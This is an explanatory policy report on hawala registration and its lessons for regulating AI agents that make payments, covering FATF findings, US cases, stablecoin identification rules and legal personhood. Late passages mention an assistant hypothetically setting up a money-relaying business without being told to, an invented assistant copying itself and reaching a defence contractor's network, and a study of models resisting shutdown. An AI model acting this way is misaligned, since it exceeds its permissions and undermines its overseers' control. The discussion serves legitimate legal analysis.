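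Nearly 70 percent of respondents also reported new technology and a shift towards what FATF calls "digital hawala". In simple arrangements, an operator takes orders on WhatsApp and still settles in cash or goods. In more advanced ones, customers start a transfer from a payment app, and operators settle with each other in stablecoins. Some jurisdictions had seen AI tools that split up transactions or moved money through mule accounts, which are bank accounts that other people open for launderers or lend to them. The tools could also generate payments that looked like ordinary business.

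Some hawala operators still use older methods alongside digital ones. When Turkish authorities traced a digital hawala cell that financed Islamic State, they seized handwritten ledgers and about $554,000 in cash.

These figures do not show that 25 years of registration failed, because they measure whether hawala and its misuse exist, and registration was never meant to abolish hawala. In the 90 percent figure, a jurisdiction with one small operator counts as much as one with a thousand. The 80 percent figure comes from officials' ranking of the channels that launderers use, and a channel can keep its rank while the amount of crime rises or falls.

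These figures can miss large changes in money laundering. Suppose 100 of a country's 1,000 hawala operators launder money for drug gangs. The country introduces registration, 600 operators sign up, and the number who launder money falls to 60. Laundering through hawala may have fallen by 40 percent, but the country would still tell FATF that hawala existed and that professional launderers relied on it. It would give the same answers if the number of launderers had risen to 150.

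It is hard to judge whether registration worked without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Similar countries with and without the rule are hard to compare because FATF has asked every country to license or register operators since 2001. Comparing the same country before and after is also hard because few governments measured hawala before then. Nukta's *FATF warns hawala and underground banking are fueling global money laundering* reports FATF's finding that misuse was widespread whether or not a country legally recognised such services. So neither registration nor prohibition has eliminated misuse, but this finding does not show which of them leaves less of it.

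How much misuse officials see also depends on how hard they look. In September 2010, the US Treasury's FinCEN sent banks guidance on recognising informal transfer systems and asked them to use a particular label in their reports. Reports with that label rose by more than 500 percent. Hawala had not grown sixfold, and nobody had established how many of the reports involved real hawala operators. According to Moonstone, FATF cautioned in 2026 that limits on detection make it impossible to reliably estimate how common misuse is or compare regions.

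FATF's 2013 survey doesn't provide a baseline either. In it, 86 percent of the 28 countries that answered said hawala was vulnerable to money laundering. The 2026 figure is similar, but the questions and the countries were different. Very few of the countries that answered yes in 2013 could point to convictions, and some said they had no data to support their view.

Registration would also have different effects on the three types of operator that FATF described in 2013. Legitimate operators mainly send small sums for migrants and traders. Mixed operators serve honest customers but also move illicit money, sometimes without knowing it. Criminal operators set up or expand their business to serve criminals, and a professional money launderer often runs the network.

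A legitimate operator may register if the process is cheap, and one with both legitimate and criminal customers may start to notice suspicious ones once he has to identify them. A criminal operator has little reason to register except as a cover. The 2026 study concentrated on professional launderers, the group least likely to comply.

A hawala network can change type. According to FATF, it may begin by sending workers' wages home, grow into a busy route and then attract criminals. Registration could matter most at the middle stage, while the operators still have honest customers and a lawful business to protect.

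In its harsh 2013 assessment, FATF criticized weak supervision more than registration itself, saying that the world had been "largely ineffective" in supervising operators in the first decade after 9/11. Only 11 of the 21 countries surveyed had a specific way to find illegal operators, and most had rarely punished anyone in the previous five years. The survey is therefore better evidence of how registration works with little enforcement than of how it works with serious enforcement.

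### The critics' case

Critics say that better enforcement would not be enough, because governments wrote the rules for banks. Petterchak argues that a decentralised trade of independent brokers is poorly suited to US financial regulation, and that few operators comply voluntarily. He describes illegal methods as widespread in the trade, and wants regulators to change the rules so that operators can afford to leave the underground economy.

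Cost is a large part of Petterchak's argument. He writes that hawala commissions rarely exceed 1 percent, while ordinary remittance companies charge several times more because they pay for premises, insurance, auditors, compliance and tax. Western Union, he writes, charged about 7 percent to send money to Somalia and could deliver it to only one office, in the far north.

The operator in Dubai who sends 1,000 dirhams a month for each of 100 workers keeps 2,000 dirhams a month in fees. If training, bookkeeping and audits cost him 2,500 dirhams a month, and he earns nothing extra on the exchange rate, he would lose money by complying with the registration rules. He could give up the service, carry on without registering, or raise his price, which might lead some of the workers to switch to an unregistered competitor.

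Critics also object to the way the policy began. The anthropologist Ballard described how, as the Taliban fled Kabul, US Treasury secretary Paul O'Neill announced a global alliance to pursue the financiers of terrorism, with hawala as a target. Ballard pointed out that most operators saw themselves as running money transmission businesses, and that many of their customers were migrant workers who wanted a cheap way to send savings home.

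The best-known casualty of that campaign was Al-Barakaat, then Somalia's largest remittance company. On 7 November 2001, the US government froze its assets and raided its American offices, alleging that it had channelled money to al Qaeda. Somalia had no working banking system, so many families lost their main way to receive money from abroad. FBI agents later examined the company's records in the UAE and found no proof that it had funded al Qaeda, according to Roth and colleagues' study for the 9/11 Commission. In 2002 the Treasury took some of the American businesses and people off its sanctions list.

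The US government acted against Al-Barakaat under sanctions law, so the case is not direct evidence about registration. But it may have affected how other operators weighed the risks and benefits of registering. Al-Barakaat was easy to close because it had offices, bank accounts and a name. An operator who kept no written records and held his cash outside the banks would have been much harder to find.

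Registered businesses have also lost their bank accounts. In 2013, Barclays told about 250 money transfer businesses in Britain that it would close their accounts. One of them was Dahabshiil, which was authorised in the UK and was the largest remittance company serving Somalia. Barclays did not accuse it of a crime, but regarded the sector as too risky. Dahabshiil sued under competition law, and in November 2013 the High Court ordered Barclays to keep the account open until a trial. They settled in 2014, and Dahabshiil got more time to find another arrangement.

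A money transfer business that loses its bank account can't easily pay its partners abroad by bank transfer. It may have to use couriers, goods or unregistered operators instead, all of which give the authorities less information. The bank may be acting rationally when it closes the account, because it earns modest fees from the business and could face a very large penalty if the business's customers turn out to be criminals.

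At first FATF presented account closures as progress. Its 2013 study described Project Quaver, in which British police and regulators taught banks to recognise criminal methods in the money transfer sector. Banks then closed high-risk accounts, refused some types of payment and demanded independent audits, and FATF praised their "improved attitude to risk". By 2026 it was more worried about the side effects. According to Nukta, FATF warned that pressure on banks to drop risky customers may push honest users, and even some regulated transfer businesses, towards informal channels.

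The UAE has tried to avoid this problem. Registered operators there must hold an account at a local bank for settlement, according to Khaleej Times' *For the first time in EMEA, digital channels account for more fraud*. Banks must refuse unregistered operators and report them. The central bank encourages banks to accept registered operators but does not require them to, so an operator could follow every other rule and still fail to meet the account requirement if every bank declined it.

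Nobody knows how much of the trade these pressures have driven underground. Development specialists raised the concern before 2013, and FATF replied that hard evidence was difficult to find. Low registration fits both the critics' explanation, that the rules cost too much, and FATF's, that operators rarely face punishment for ignoring them. Stricter enforcement would mainly hurt honest operators and their customers if the critics are right, while making the rules cheaper to follow would not by itself lead many more operators to register if FATF is right.

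Pakistan tried to attract customers away from hawala by improving formal services. From April 2009, its government and central bank recruited more banks to handle remittances, sped up payments between them and compensated families for delays. Remittances through official channels rose from $7.8 billion in the financial year that ended in June 2009 to $13.9 billion four years later. They had also doubled in the five years before that, so the programme cannot be credited with the whole increase. Still, it gave people a reason to leave hawala without requiring the authorities to find the operators.

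### A way to sort operators

Supporters of registration can accept that many operators will never sign up. Registration still separates operators who are willing to comply from those who aren't, and gives prosecutors a simple offence to charge the second group with.

In the US case against ZSQ Exchange, a hawala business in Fremont, California, an informant bought two kilograms of heroin from a trafficking group in Maryland and followed instructions to pay through five bank accounts. The money reached a trafficker in Peshawar. The investigation led to ZSQ and its owner, Qader Qudus, whose accounts had received more than $1.2 million in a year. ZSQ operated openly, with a website that explained how to deposit money and gave the addresses of its offices in Kabul, Peshawar and four other cities. Qudus pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money transmitting business. The court sentenced him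 to 27 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $406,640.

As in the Younis case, prosecutors did not have to prove what the operator knew about the money. The offence can also help them reach other people. In another US case, the owner of a trading company that secretly moved money to and from Iran pleaded guilty to the same offence and to a sanctions charge. He later agreed to cooperate and admitted working with relatives and a hawala operator in Iran.

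A register also makes unregistered operators easier to find. FinCEN searches banks' reports for words such as "unlicensed" and checks the names against its list of registered businesses. It contacts businesses that are missing from the list, asks what they do and, if necessary, helps them register. Some cases go to inspectors or enforcement staff. In Malaysia and Australia, regulated businesses have reported unregulated ones to the authorities. They have a commercial reason to do so, because unregulated competitors avoid the cost of compliance.

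How well this sorting works depends on how many honest operators register. Suppose a country has 300 operators, 20 of them criminal. If all 280 honest operators register, nearly everyone missing from the list deserves investigation. If only 26 do, 274 operators are missing, and more than nine out of ten of them are honest people who found the rules too expensive, complicated or frightening. The offence of operating unregistered is just as easy to prove in both cases, but in the second it is weak evidence that an operator is dangerous.

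Illegal operators can also pass as legitimate ones. FATF reported that in many countries, people working as payout agents for regulated businesses were also secretly running illegal hawala. A customer, bank or inspector who checked the register would have found nothing wrong.

The offence is also useful only if a government is willing to enforce it. In early 2007, after a long investigation with Britain, Italy and the United States, police in Dubai arrested a man suspected of laundering money for criminal networks in at least six countries. They released him soon afterwards, and he moved his business to India. Indian authorities brought charges only after further cooperation with the United States. FATF noted that the most dangerous networks rely on no single country being able to see all of their members.

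### What registration achieved

The clearest benefit of registration is that it lets the authorities check an operator's account of his business against somebody else's. An Australian case in FATF's 2013 study shows how. A remittance dealer reported his transactions to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence unit, as the law required. His banks separately reported the transactions that they handled for him. Over ten months, the two sets of reports looked like this:

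| | Reported by the dealer | Reported by his banks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposits | A$48 million | A$92 million | A$44 million |
| Transfers abroad | A$55 million | A$95 million | A$40 million |

The dealer also said that most of the money went to Iran, while the banks' reports showed a large share going to the UAE. AUSTRAC had already noticed a sudden rise in his cash business, and the mismatch made it suspect that he was handling the proceeds of crime. Police arrested two people and froze A$1.2 million, but never established where the money had come from.

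In this case the authorities identified the operator and an associate, but not the people whose money he was moving. Identifying customers is the part of the policy about which least is known. FATF, UNODC and the UAE central bank have counted countries, operators, applications and fines, but none of them has published how often police asked a registered hawala operator about a suspicious transfer and learned the real name of the person behind it.

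## Is an AI agent more like the hawala operator or the operator's customer?

An AI agent is usually closer to the customer, or more exactly to a tool the customer uses to place an order. A hawala operator moves money for many strangers as a business, while an AI agent usually spends one principal's money on that principal's purchases. But when an agent moves other people's money, the company that runs it is much more like a hawala operator.

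Who would have to register depends on whether the agent is treated as the operator or the customer. Take the travel company that uses a software firm's assistant to buy weather look-ups from a data seller. If the assistant counts as a hawala operator, somebody must register before it makes its first one-cent payment. If it counts as the travel company's tool, neither the travel company nor the software firm has to register, and the authorities depend on the bank or wallet company that serves one of them to identify who is behind the assistant.

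| If the AI agent counts as | Who registers | Whom the registered business must identify |
|---|---|---|
| A hawala operator | The agent, or whoever runs it | The principal |
| A payout agent | The business it works for, which may have to register or list the agent too | That business's customers |
| A customer | Only the gatekeeper | The agent |
| A customer's tool | Only the gatekeeper | The principal, or whoever else opened the account |

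### Four ways to classify an agent

An AI agent resembles a hawala operator in that somebody gives it an instruction and money arrives somewhere else, but the legal definitions require more than that. US rules cover anyone who, as a business, accepts money or a substitute for it from one person and transmits it to another person or place. FATF's definition covers services that accept cash or another store of value and pay a corresponding sum to a beneficiary. Buying something for oneself fits neither definition. FinCEN applied the same reasoning to crypto in 2013, when it said that people who obtain virtual currency to buy goods or services are not money services businesses. Requiring every AI shopping assistant to register would be like requiring the construction worker in Dubai to register because he hands cash to a hawala operator.

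The comparison with payout agents relies heavily on the shared word "agent". A grocer in Peshawar who hands out cash for a licensed business acts for that business, and Recommendation 14 lets the business put him on a list instead of having him register. The travel company's assistant acts for the customer, whose money it spends. A remittance company could use an AI agent to take orders and release payments, which is closer to the grocer's work, but the company would already be responsible for what its own software did. The grocer needs to be listed because he is a separate business that might hide things from the company.

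The wallet company's customer is whoever opened the account, even if an AI agent controls the wallet and sends the payment requests itself. If the customer file listed only the agent's name, such as "Travel Assistant 4", the police would have nobody to question.

The remaining comparison, to a tool, fits most agents best. When the worker in Dubai orders a transfer by telephone, the operator has to identify the worker, not the telephone. Unlike a telephone, though, an AI agent may choose whom to pay. Mondaq's *When AI Clicks Pay* describes several arrangements. In the most common, the AI helps with the shopping but the user approves each payment. In others, the user sets conditions in advance, or gives the agent a goal and leaves it to find and carry out the transactions.

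An employee with a company card also chooses whom to pay, though, and nobody treats him as a money transfer business. His freedom to choose makes it harder to tell whether the company wanted a particular purchase, but he is still spending the company's money. Klungness and colleagues similarly conclude that US licensing depends on how much authority the platform keeps over the payments, not on whether its system is "autonomous".

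### When a platform starts to move money for others

Under US law, a company may need a licence if it receives money to pass on, or meaningfully controls the movement of money on someone else's behalf. According to Klungness and colleagues, these rules probably don't cover a company that cannot redirect, withhold or delay its users' payments, but may cover one that can, even if it markets its product as a shopping assistant.

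This can discourage developers from building in protection against fraud. Suppose an agent is about to send $10,000 to a supplier whose account details changed overnight, a common sign of fraud. A platform that can pause the payment might save the money, but Klungness and colleagues warn that this control could bring the platform under the licensing rules even when its purpose is to prevent fraud. A developer who wants to avoid a licence can give up the power to intervene. Customers then lose a safeguard, and the authorities lose a business that might have had to identify those customers. Hawala operators never had this choice, because they could not do the work without taking the customer's money.

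US regulators have not settled when an AI agent is more like a hawala operator and when it is more like the operator's customer, so the following cases apply existing definitions to new facts. The companies and sums are invented.

### A household's shopping agent

A family wants a washing machine for no more than $600. They give an AI agent a card token with that limit, and the agent waits until a suitable model falls to $540 and buys it.

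The bank that issued the card provides the regulated service, and its customer is the parent who holds the account. Under US and FATF definitions, neither the family nor the app's developer is moving money for others. If police needed to know who had paid for the machine, they could ask the bank, just as they could if the parent had typed in the card number themselves.

If the agent bought two machines by mistake, the family and the bank might disagree over whether the family had authorised the second one. Klungness and colleagues regard that question as unresolved under US consumer law. The answer affects who bears the loss, but not who has to register.

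Some changes to the facts would matter more:

- The developer collects $600 from the family into its own account and pays the shop from there. It is now receiving one person's money and sending it to another, so it would need either a licence or an exemption.
- The parent starts using the agent to pay other people's bills. An occasional favour is not a business. But if the parent did it every week for the whole street and charged 2 percent, US law would require registration.
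- The family pays from an unhosted wallet. They still don't have to register, since the money is their own, but there may no longer be a bank that knows their name.

### A company that pays suppliers for thousands of clients

A company runs AI agents for 3,000 restaurants. The agents compare invoices with deliveries, decide when to pay, and send the money to suppliers. Each restaurant spends $10,000 a month through the agents, for a total of $30 million. Whether the company has to register depends mostly on where the money is held before the agents spend it.

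In the simplest arrangement, each restaurant keeps its money in its own bank account and limits what the agents may spend. The agents instruct the bank, which makes the payments. The bank provides the regulated service, and each restaurant is its customer. The company sells software and probably doesn't need a licence if it cannot redirect or hold back a payment.

Suppose the restaurants pay their $10,000 into the company's account, and the agents pay the suppliers from there. The company then takes in money from thousands of clients and delivers it to other people for a fee, much as a hawala operator does. In the United States, it would probably be a money transmitter. The exemption for some payment processors requires an agreement with the seller, and this company works for the buyers. FATF's standard would also require a licence or registration. If the company held and paid out stablecoins,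 FATF would call it a virtual asset service provider, its term for a business that exchanges, transfers or keeps crypto assets for others.

The company would register once, no matter how many agents it ran, and the 3,000 restaurants would be its customers. Its records would be important because the bank can't see the restaurants behind the pooled account. When an agent pays $400 for vegetables, the supplier's bank may see only the company's name, much as a bank handling a settlement payment between Dubai and Peshawar would see only two shopkeepers.

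The $400 payment is below the $3,000 at which US rules on individual transfers begin to require customer details. FATF's standard is stricter here. A restaurant that signs up for a monthly service has a lasting relationship with the company, so the company must identify the restaurant however small its payments are. The company would probably know its clients anyway, since it has to bill them.

A third arrangement is harder to classify. Each restaurant keeps stablecoins in its own wallet, but a payment needs two keys, and the company holds one. The company can block a payment but can't make one alone. Klungness and colleagues include shared keys among the features likely to attract closer scrutiny, so the company could not safely assume that it was only selling software.

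### An agent that passes on other agents' money

An AI agent is most like a hawala operator when it takes money from other agents and delivers it elsewhere. For example, 500 agents run by different firms might need to pay data sellers on a blockchain where the agents hold no tokens. They could send stablecoins to a routing agent on their own blockchain, which would deduct 1 percent and pay the sellers from tokens it already holds on the sellers' blockchain. If each agent sent $20 a day, the routing agent would handle $10,000 and earn $100 a day. Like the partner in Peshawar, it would pay from money already on hand, so the tokens it receives wouldn't have to move to the other blockchain.

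Whoever runs the routing agent as a business provides the regulated service. If that is a US company, it would probably have to register with FinCEN and get state licences. FATF's standard for virtual asset service providers would probably also cover the company, because it transfers crypto assets for other people. Its customers would be the firms behind the 500 agents, or the principals those firms act for.

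Identifying them would be harder than in a hawala shop. The operator in Dubai can ask the man at the counter for his passport, but the routing agent receives a payment from a wallet address. The company could accept payments only from agents whose firms had already opened an account. This would work, but it would give up one of the service's main attractions, that agents can use it without arranging anything in advance.

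The answer would change if all 500 agents belonged to one company, because the company would then be moving its own money between its own wallets. An outsider might not be able to tell that one company owned them all. Ling and colleagues observe that platforms fund many agents' wallets from one treasury, which suggests that a blockchain record alone can't show whether two wallets have unrelated owners.

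It would also change if the agent sold something of its own. Suppose the 500 agents each pay it for a travel forecast, and it spends most of the money on raw weather data. On the blockchain this looks much the same, with money coming in and slightly less going out. But the agent's owner owes its customers a forecast, not delivery of their money. If the price of raw data doubled, the owner would bear the loss, whereas a money transmitter has to deliver the agreed sum. US rules exempt businesses that pass on money only as an integral part of selling a service other than money transmission.

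An x402 facilitator, the business that relays signed stablecoin payments to a blockchain, resembles a hawala operator less closely. It can refuse to relay a payment, but it never holds the payer's tokens, so it is more like a messenger. A regulator could still ask how much control it has in practice.

### The US proposal on stablecoin customers

Stablecoin issuers might seem best placed to identify the people behind agents' payments, because they create every token. US law already treats issuers as money transmitters, the same category as hawala operators. In June 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators proposed holding issuers to a standard closer to the one for banks. The proposal, FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), would implement part of the GENIUS Act, a 2025 US stablecoin law.

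Money transmitters must have procedures for verifying customers, but they do not need the full customer identification programme that banks have. Under the proposal, an issuer would need such a programme and would have to collect four pieces of information before it opened an account:

1. The customer's name.
2. A date of birth, or a date of formation for a company or other organisation.
3. An address. A post office box or virtual office would not count as a physical location.
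4. An identification number. For a US customer this would be a taxpayer number, while a foreigner could give a passport number or the number of another suitable government document.

The issuer would then have to verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time and keep the identifying information for five years after the account closed. It would also need a procedure for refusing or closing accounts when it could not establish who the customer was. The regulators considered lighter duties for small issuers, but thought criminals could exploit them to enter the financial system.

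A customer would be a person who opens a new account, which the proposal defines as a formal relationship with the issuer. A person could form that relationship by buying tokens directly from the issuer, redeeming them for dollars, or having the issuer hold them, but not merely by owning the issuer's tokens.

Suppose an exchange buys a million dollars' worth of tokens from an issuer and sells $10 worth to the software firm. The travel company's assistant then makes 1,000 one-cent payments to the data seller. The exchange would normally be the issuer's customer. The software firm, the travel company and the data seller would not, because their transfers involve the issuer only through a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that updates the record of who holds the tokens. If the data seller later redeemed its tokens with the issuer for dollars, it could become a customer too.

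FinCEN and the other regulators gave two reasons for leaving out transfers between later holders. First, when somebody uses an issuer's smart contract, the issuer does not receive the information it would need to verify that person's identity. Second, if every transfer created a customer, issuers would have to identify individual users all over the world, which the regulators thought "could potentially cripple the industry". Similarly, a bank identifies the customer who withdraws cash, but not everybody who later receives it. But this exclusion applies to the kind of payment that AI agents make with stablecoins.

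The regulators asked whether to extend the rules to some of these later transfers. In August, PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) reported that regulators wanted the rules to explicitly cover businesses that have customer relationships with later holders. Those businesses could include exchanges and hosted wallet providers, but an unhosted wallet has no such business behind it.

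The proposal also defines a "digital asset service provider", which would be relevant to the routing agent. The term covers a person or organisation that, for profit, engages in activities such as exchanging crypto assets, keeping them for others or transferring them to a third party. It excludes blockchain protocols, the work of developing them, and certain software that leaves users in control of their own assets. A company that takes tokens from 500 agents and pays out for a fee looks more like the included businesses than the excluded software. The definition would apply only to the customer identification rules for issuers, so it does not settle whether the company needs a money transmitter licence.

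The rule was still not final in October 2026. That month, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the four banking regulators, issued its main stablecoin rule, which takes effect on 18 January 2027. That rule left money laundering and sanctions requirements to a separate rulemaking (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). The law firm Troutman (2026) expected the final customer identification rule in 2027. Issuers would have 12 months to comply, so the duties might not apply until 2028.

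### Could an AI agent be an issuer's customer?

The proposal does not mention AI agents. The law firm McGuireWoods noted this in *FinCEN Proposes Full CIP Regime for Stablecoins; Comment Period Open to Issuers* (2026), but thought the requirements might limit agents' ability to be an issuer's direct customers, because agents have no addresses or government identification numbers.

The definition of a customer may be a bigger obstacle than the missing paperwork. A customer has to be a person, which FinCEN's rules define as an individual, a company or another body that the law recognises, so an agent would not qualify even if it had a street address.

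Under the proposal, if someone opens an account for a group that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, that individual is the customer. If an AI agent counted as a similar entity, the issuer would by the same logic have to identify the individual who opened the account for it. Either way, the issuer's file would name a human or an organisation.

McGuireWoods' reading therefore concerns only accounts with an issuer, and agents could still use stablecoins. The travel company could open an account in its own name and let the assistant spend the tokens, or an agent could receive tokens from somebody else and never deal with the issuer. If the software firm opened the account, the four pieces of information would describe the firm, not its clients.

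### Which hawala rules fit which agent

The rules for hawala carry over to the three cases in different ways:

| Rule for hawala operators | Household's shopping agent | Company paying suppliers from a pooled account | Agent passing on other agents' money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration or licensing | The bank already has a licence | The company registers | Whoever runs the agent registers |
| Customer identification | The bank identifies the account holder | The company identifies each restaurant | The operator identifies the firms behind the agents, starting from wallet addresses |
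| Records and reports of suspicious payments | The bank's duty | The company's duty | The operator's duty |
| Register or list of payout agents | Does not fit | Fits only if other businesses deliver money for the company | Fits only if other businesses deliver money for the operator |

Registration is therefore most useful for companies that hold or control many principals' money. For an agent that spends its own principal's money, the useful part of the hawala rules is the requirement that a gatekeeper identify its customers, which helps only if the payment passes through a gatekeeper.

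The travel company's assistant could belong in either group. If the travel company pays from its own account, nobody else needs to register. If the software firm collects money from hundreds of clients and pays for all their look-ups from one wallet, the firm starts to resemble the company with 3,000 restaurants. Investigators would then need the software firm's records to find the travel company, and a duty to register and identify clients would give the firm a legal reason to keep those records.

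## Does it matter that an AI agent is not a legal person?

An AI agent's lack of legal personhood matters little for deciding who is responsible, because the law can usually hold the person or company behind the agent liable, as it does with other tools. It matters more for the register, because a hawala operator is one person and needs one entry, while an AI agent may run as a thousand copies that all shut down within hours. A register can avoid this problem by listing companies instead of agents, but then an entry may name a shell company whose owner nobody has recorded.

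### What a register asks of the people on it

A hawala operator who registers must be able to own and owe money, receive official notices, keep records, and be penalized for breaking the rules. Software can do much of the practical work, but each of these requirements also has a legal side.

| Demand | What an AI agent can do | What takes a person in law |
|---|---|---|
| Own and owe money | Hold a wallet's secret key and send payments | Own the tokens, owe a debt, answer a lawsuit |
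| Receive official notices | Read and answer a message within seconds | Bear the consequences of missing a deadline |
| Keep records | Log every payment and instruction | Answer for a missing log years later |
| Pay a fine | Transfer the money | Lose money of one's own |
| Accept a ban | Stop working when somebody revokes its key | Stay out of the business, under any key |
| Go to jail | Nothing comparable | Lose one's liberty |

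When the UAE's central bank fined hawala operators 50,000 dirhams, the operators lost their own money. An AI agent could send the same sum, but the tokens in its wallet belong to somebody else, usually its principal, so the fine would fall on the principal. If the wallet held only $10, the authorities would have to find the principal to collect the rest.

An agent could easily keep better records than most hawala operators. But FATF's standard is to keep records for five years, and many agents run for minutes, so a person or company has to keep the records after the agent stops running.

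### FATF's standards bind persons, not software

FATF set out its position on software in its July 2026 *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)*. Decentralised finance consists of services, such as trading and lending, that run through programs on a blockchain. FATF wrote that its standards apply "whenever a natural or legal person provides financial services". A natural person is a human being, and a legal person is an organisation, such as a company, that can own property and go to court in its own name. FATF's definition of a virtual asset service provider also begins with "any natural or legal person", so a software application cannot be a provider, whatever it does.

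FATF counts partnerships and foundations as persons, and it looks for whoever has control or sufficient influence over a service, even one advertised as having nobody in charge. FATF was not writing about AI agents, but by the same logic the company that runs the routing agent with 500 customers, not the agent, would have to register.

### Looking through the agent to its principal

Many lawyers would say that an AI agent's lack of legal personhood is no obstacle, because the law has long dealt with machines that act without a human approving each step. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states, has the term "electronic agent" for a program that somebody uses to start an action without an individual's review.

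In *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (2026), Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues find this a closer fit than the ordinary law of agency, which expects an agent to consent to act for somebody. They expect the authorities to spend little time on whether software can consent and to ask instead who authorised the payment, who controlled it and who benefited. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

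This argument works best where liability does not depend on what anybody knew, as with US sanctions. Americans and American companies may not pay anyone on the sanctions list of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that enforces sanctions. OFAC can impose a civil penalty even on a payer who did not know the recipient was listed. It recently added two wallet addresses linked to Iran's central bank to the list. The stablecoin issuer Tether and US law enforcement had frozen about $344 million in tokens tied to those wallets.

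Suppose the travel company is American and its assistant buys weather data from a seller whose wallet is on the list. Nobody at the company chose the seller or saw the address. Neither that nor the assistant's inability to form an intention would be a defence, because the rule doesn't require intent.

It is harder to decide which company should pay. Enzer and colleagues would look at who funded the wallet, who set the agent's permissions, who controlled the signing of payments and who could have blocked one. In this example the travel company supplied the money, but the software firm may have done everything else. Enzer and colleagues expect the authorities to look first at whoever deployed the agent. Wallet companies that sign payments and issuers that can freeze tokens could also face liability. OFAC has wide discretion and would consider whether a company had screened payments, cooperated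 and reported its own mistake. This is all a forecast by practising lawyers, written before the first enforcement action over a payment by an AI agent.

### Offences that require knowledge

Criminal penalties for breaking sanctions apply only if somebody acted wilfully or knowingly. A prosecutor can also rely on wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the truth. In Enzer and colleagues' example, a company knows that its agent deals with poorly vetted counterparties or in risky places, and purposely does no screening.

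But a company can also be honestly ignorant, and AI agents make that easier. An informant needed 21 transfers to show what Saifullah Ranjha, the Washington remittance dealer, believed about the money, and the company behind the routing agent might never speak to a customer. Suppose the agent flags 40 of the company's 500 customers in its log as likely fronts for a drug gang, and no employee reads the log. Even though the warning was on the company's computers, a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody knew of it or deliberately avoided finding out.

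Enzer and colleagues recommend that companies program agents to pause when they detect a warning sign and refer the payment to a human. The human would then know about the warning sign, so a company that feared prosecution might prefer not to build such a system, although the authorities could treat its absence as evidence of poor controls. Blycha and colleagues report a similar concern from the legal scholar Noam Kolt that an operator might reduce its liability by controlling an agent less, since a principal's liability can depend on how much control it has.

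The US offence of running an unlicensed money transmitting business avoids much of this difficulty, as it did in the Younis case. Prosecutors could use it against a company that deliberately set up the routing agent without a licence.

The offence would work less well if an agent started a money-transmitting business without being told to. Suppose the travel company's assistant, told to cut costs, begins relaying other agents' payments for a 1 percent fee. The offence applies to people who knowingly conduct, manage or own such a business, and it would be hard to say that anyone had done so until somebody at the travel company or the software firm noticed the fees. A duty to register would not help much either, because until then nobody would know there was a business to register.

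### What would one registration cover?

The UAE requires a registered hawala operator to run his business personally, so it is clear whom his certificate covers. It is much less clear what a certificate for the travel company's assistant would cover. On Monday the assistant splits its 1,000 weather look-ups among 50 sub-agents to finish sooner. On Tuesday the software firm replaces the underlying model but keeps the assistant's name and memory. On Wednesday the firm copies the setup for 300 other clients. An official could reasonably count one agent, 51 or several hundred. Splitting work among sub-agents is already common, and the developer of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 says the model can direct up to 100 of them on a single task.

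Each obvious unit of registration has a drawback:

- If each model had one entry, it would cover every unconnected person who uses that model.
- If each running copy had an entry, the register would gain and lose entries by the minute.
- If each wallet key had an entry, an operator could avoid a bad record by generating a new key, and several agents could share one.
- If each responsible company had an entry, the police would have a defendant but might not know which of its agents had paid, or for which client.

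*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the fullest account of this problem. It opens with an invented case set in 2030. A household asks its AI assistant to speed up the internet connection, and the assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which bring in agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that authorised the connection.

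The paper distinguishes two tasks that an identification system could perform. "Thin" identification links each action of an AI agent to a human principal, which the paper compares to banks' customer checks. "Thick" identification divides AI systems into distinct agents, each with stable and coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one.

They think the law will need both. A principal may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, and even a careful one cannot supervise every decision without losing the benefit of having an agent. If a shop's employee attacks a customer, a court can punish the employee as well as hold the shop liable, but when an AI agent causes harm, a court can at present act only against the principal.

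Arbel and colleagues use the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain thick identification. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna takes the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins share all their aims, punishing Anna alone also fails, because she can give Betty her money beforehand and Betty can keep pursuing those aims. A penalty therefore works only if it falls on everyone who shares the goal, which may be one twin or both.

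This test is hard to apply to software. Agents built on different companies' models can pursue the same goal, and two copies of one model may compete if their instructions differ. Observers can't yet read an agent's goals from its internal workings, so they have to infer them from its behaviour. Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when told they have no other copy. In 2025, Palisade Research told models that the computer about to shut down held their only copy, and those that already resisted shutdown did so somewhat more often.

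### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company to avoid the counting problem. Humans would own this "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AI agents would run it. It could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, so it would supply the legal abilities that an agent lacks. The agents would not become legal persons, and the proposal doesn't depend on whether they are conscious.

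For the travel company's assistant, it might work like this:

1. The travel company's owner forms an A-corp, gives the registry his name and puts in $10. If he later sells it, the sale takes effect only once the registry has recorded the new owner.
2. The registry gives the A-corp a unique number and publishes a key that others can use to check its signatures.
3. The owner gives the matching secret key to the assistant, which acts as manager.
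4. The assistant issues a limited digital permission to each of its 50 sub-agents, which lets it spend up to 20 cents on weather data.
5. Before the data seller accepts a payment, it checks the permission against the registry.

Legally, anything done with a valid permission would be the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its role, as an employer sometimes can about an employee. Nobody would have to decide whether there were 50 agents or one. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the signatures from the sub-agent to the assistant, then to the A-corp and its owner.

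The authors also think that A-corps would solve thick identification without anyone measuring an agent's goals. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp would hold both. A managing agent that gave full control to an agent with different goals could lose everything, so it would have reason to share control only with agents it trusted. Careless A-corps would run out of money and stop operating. The survivors would tend to act as single agents with coherent goals, much as firms do.

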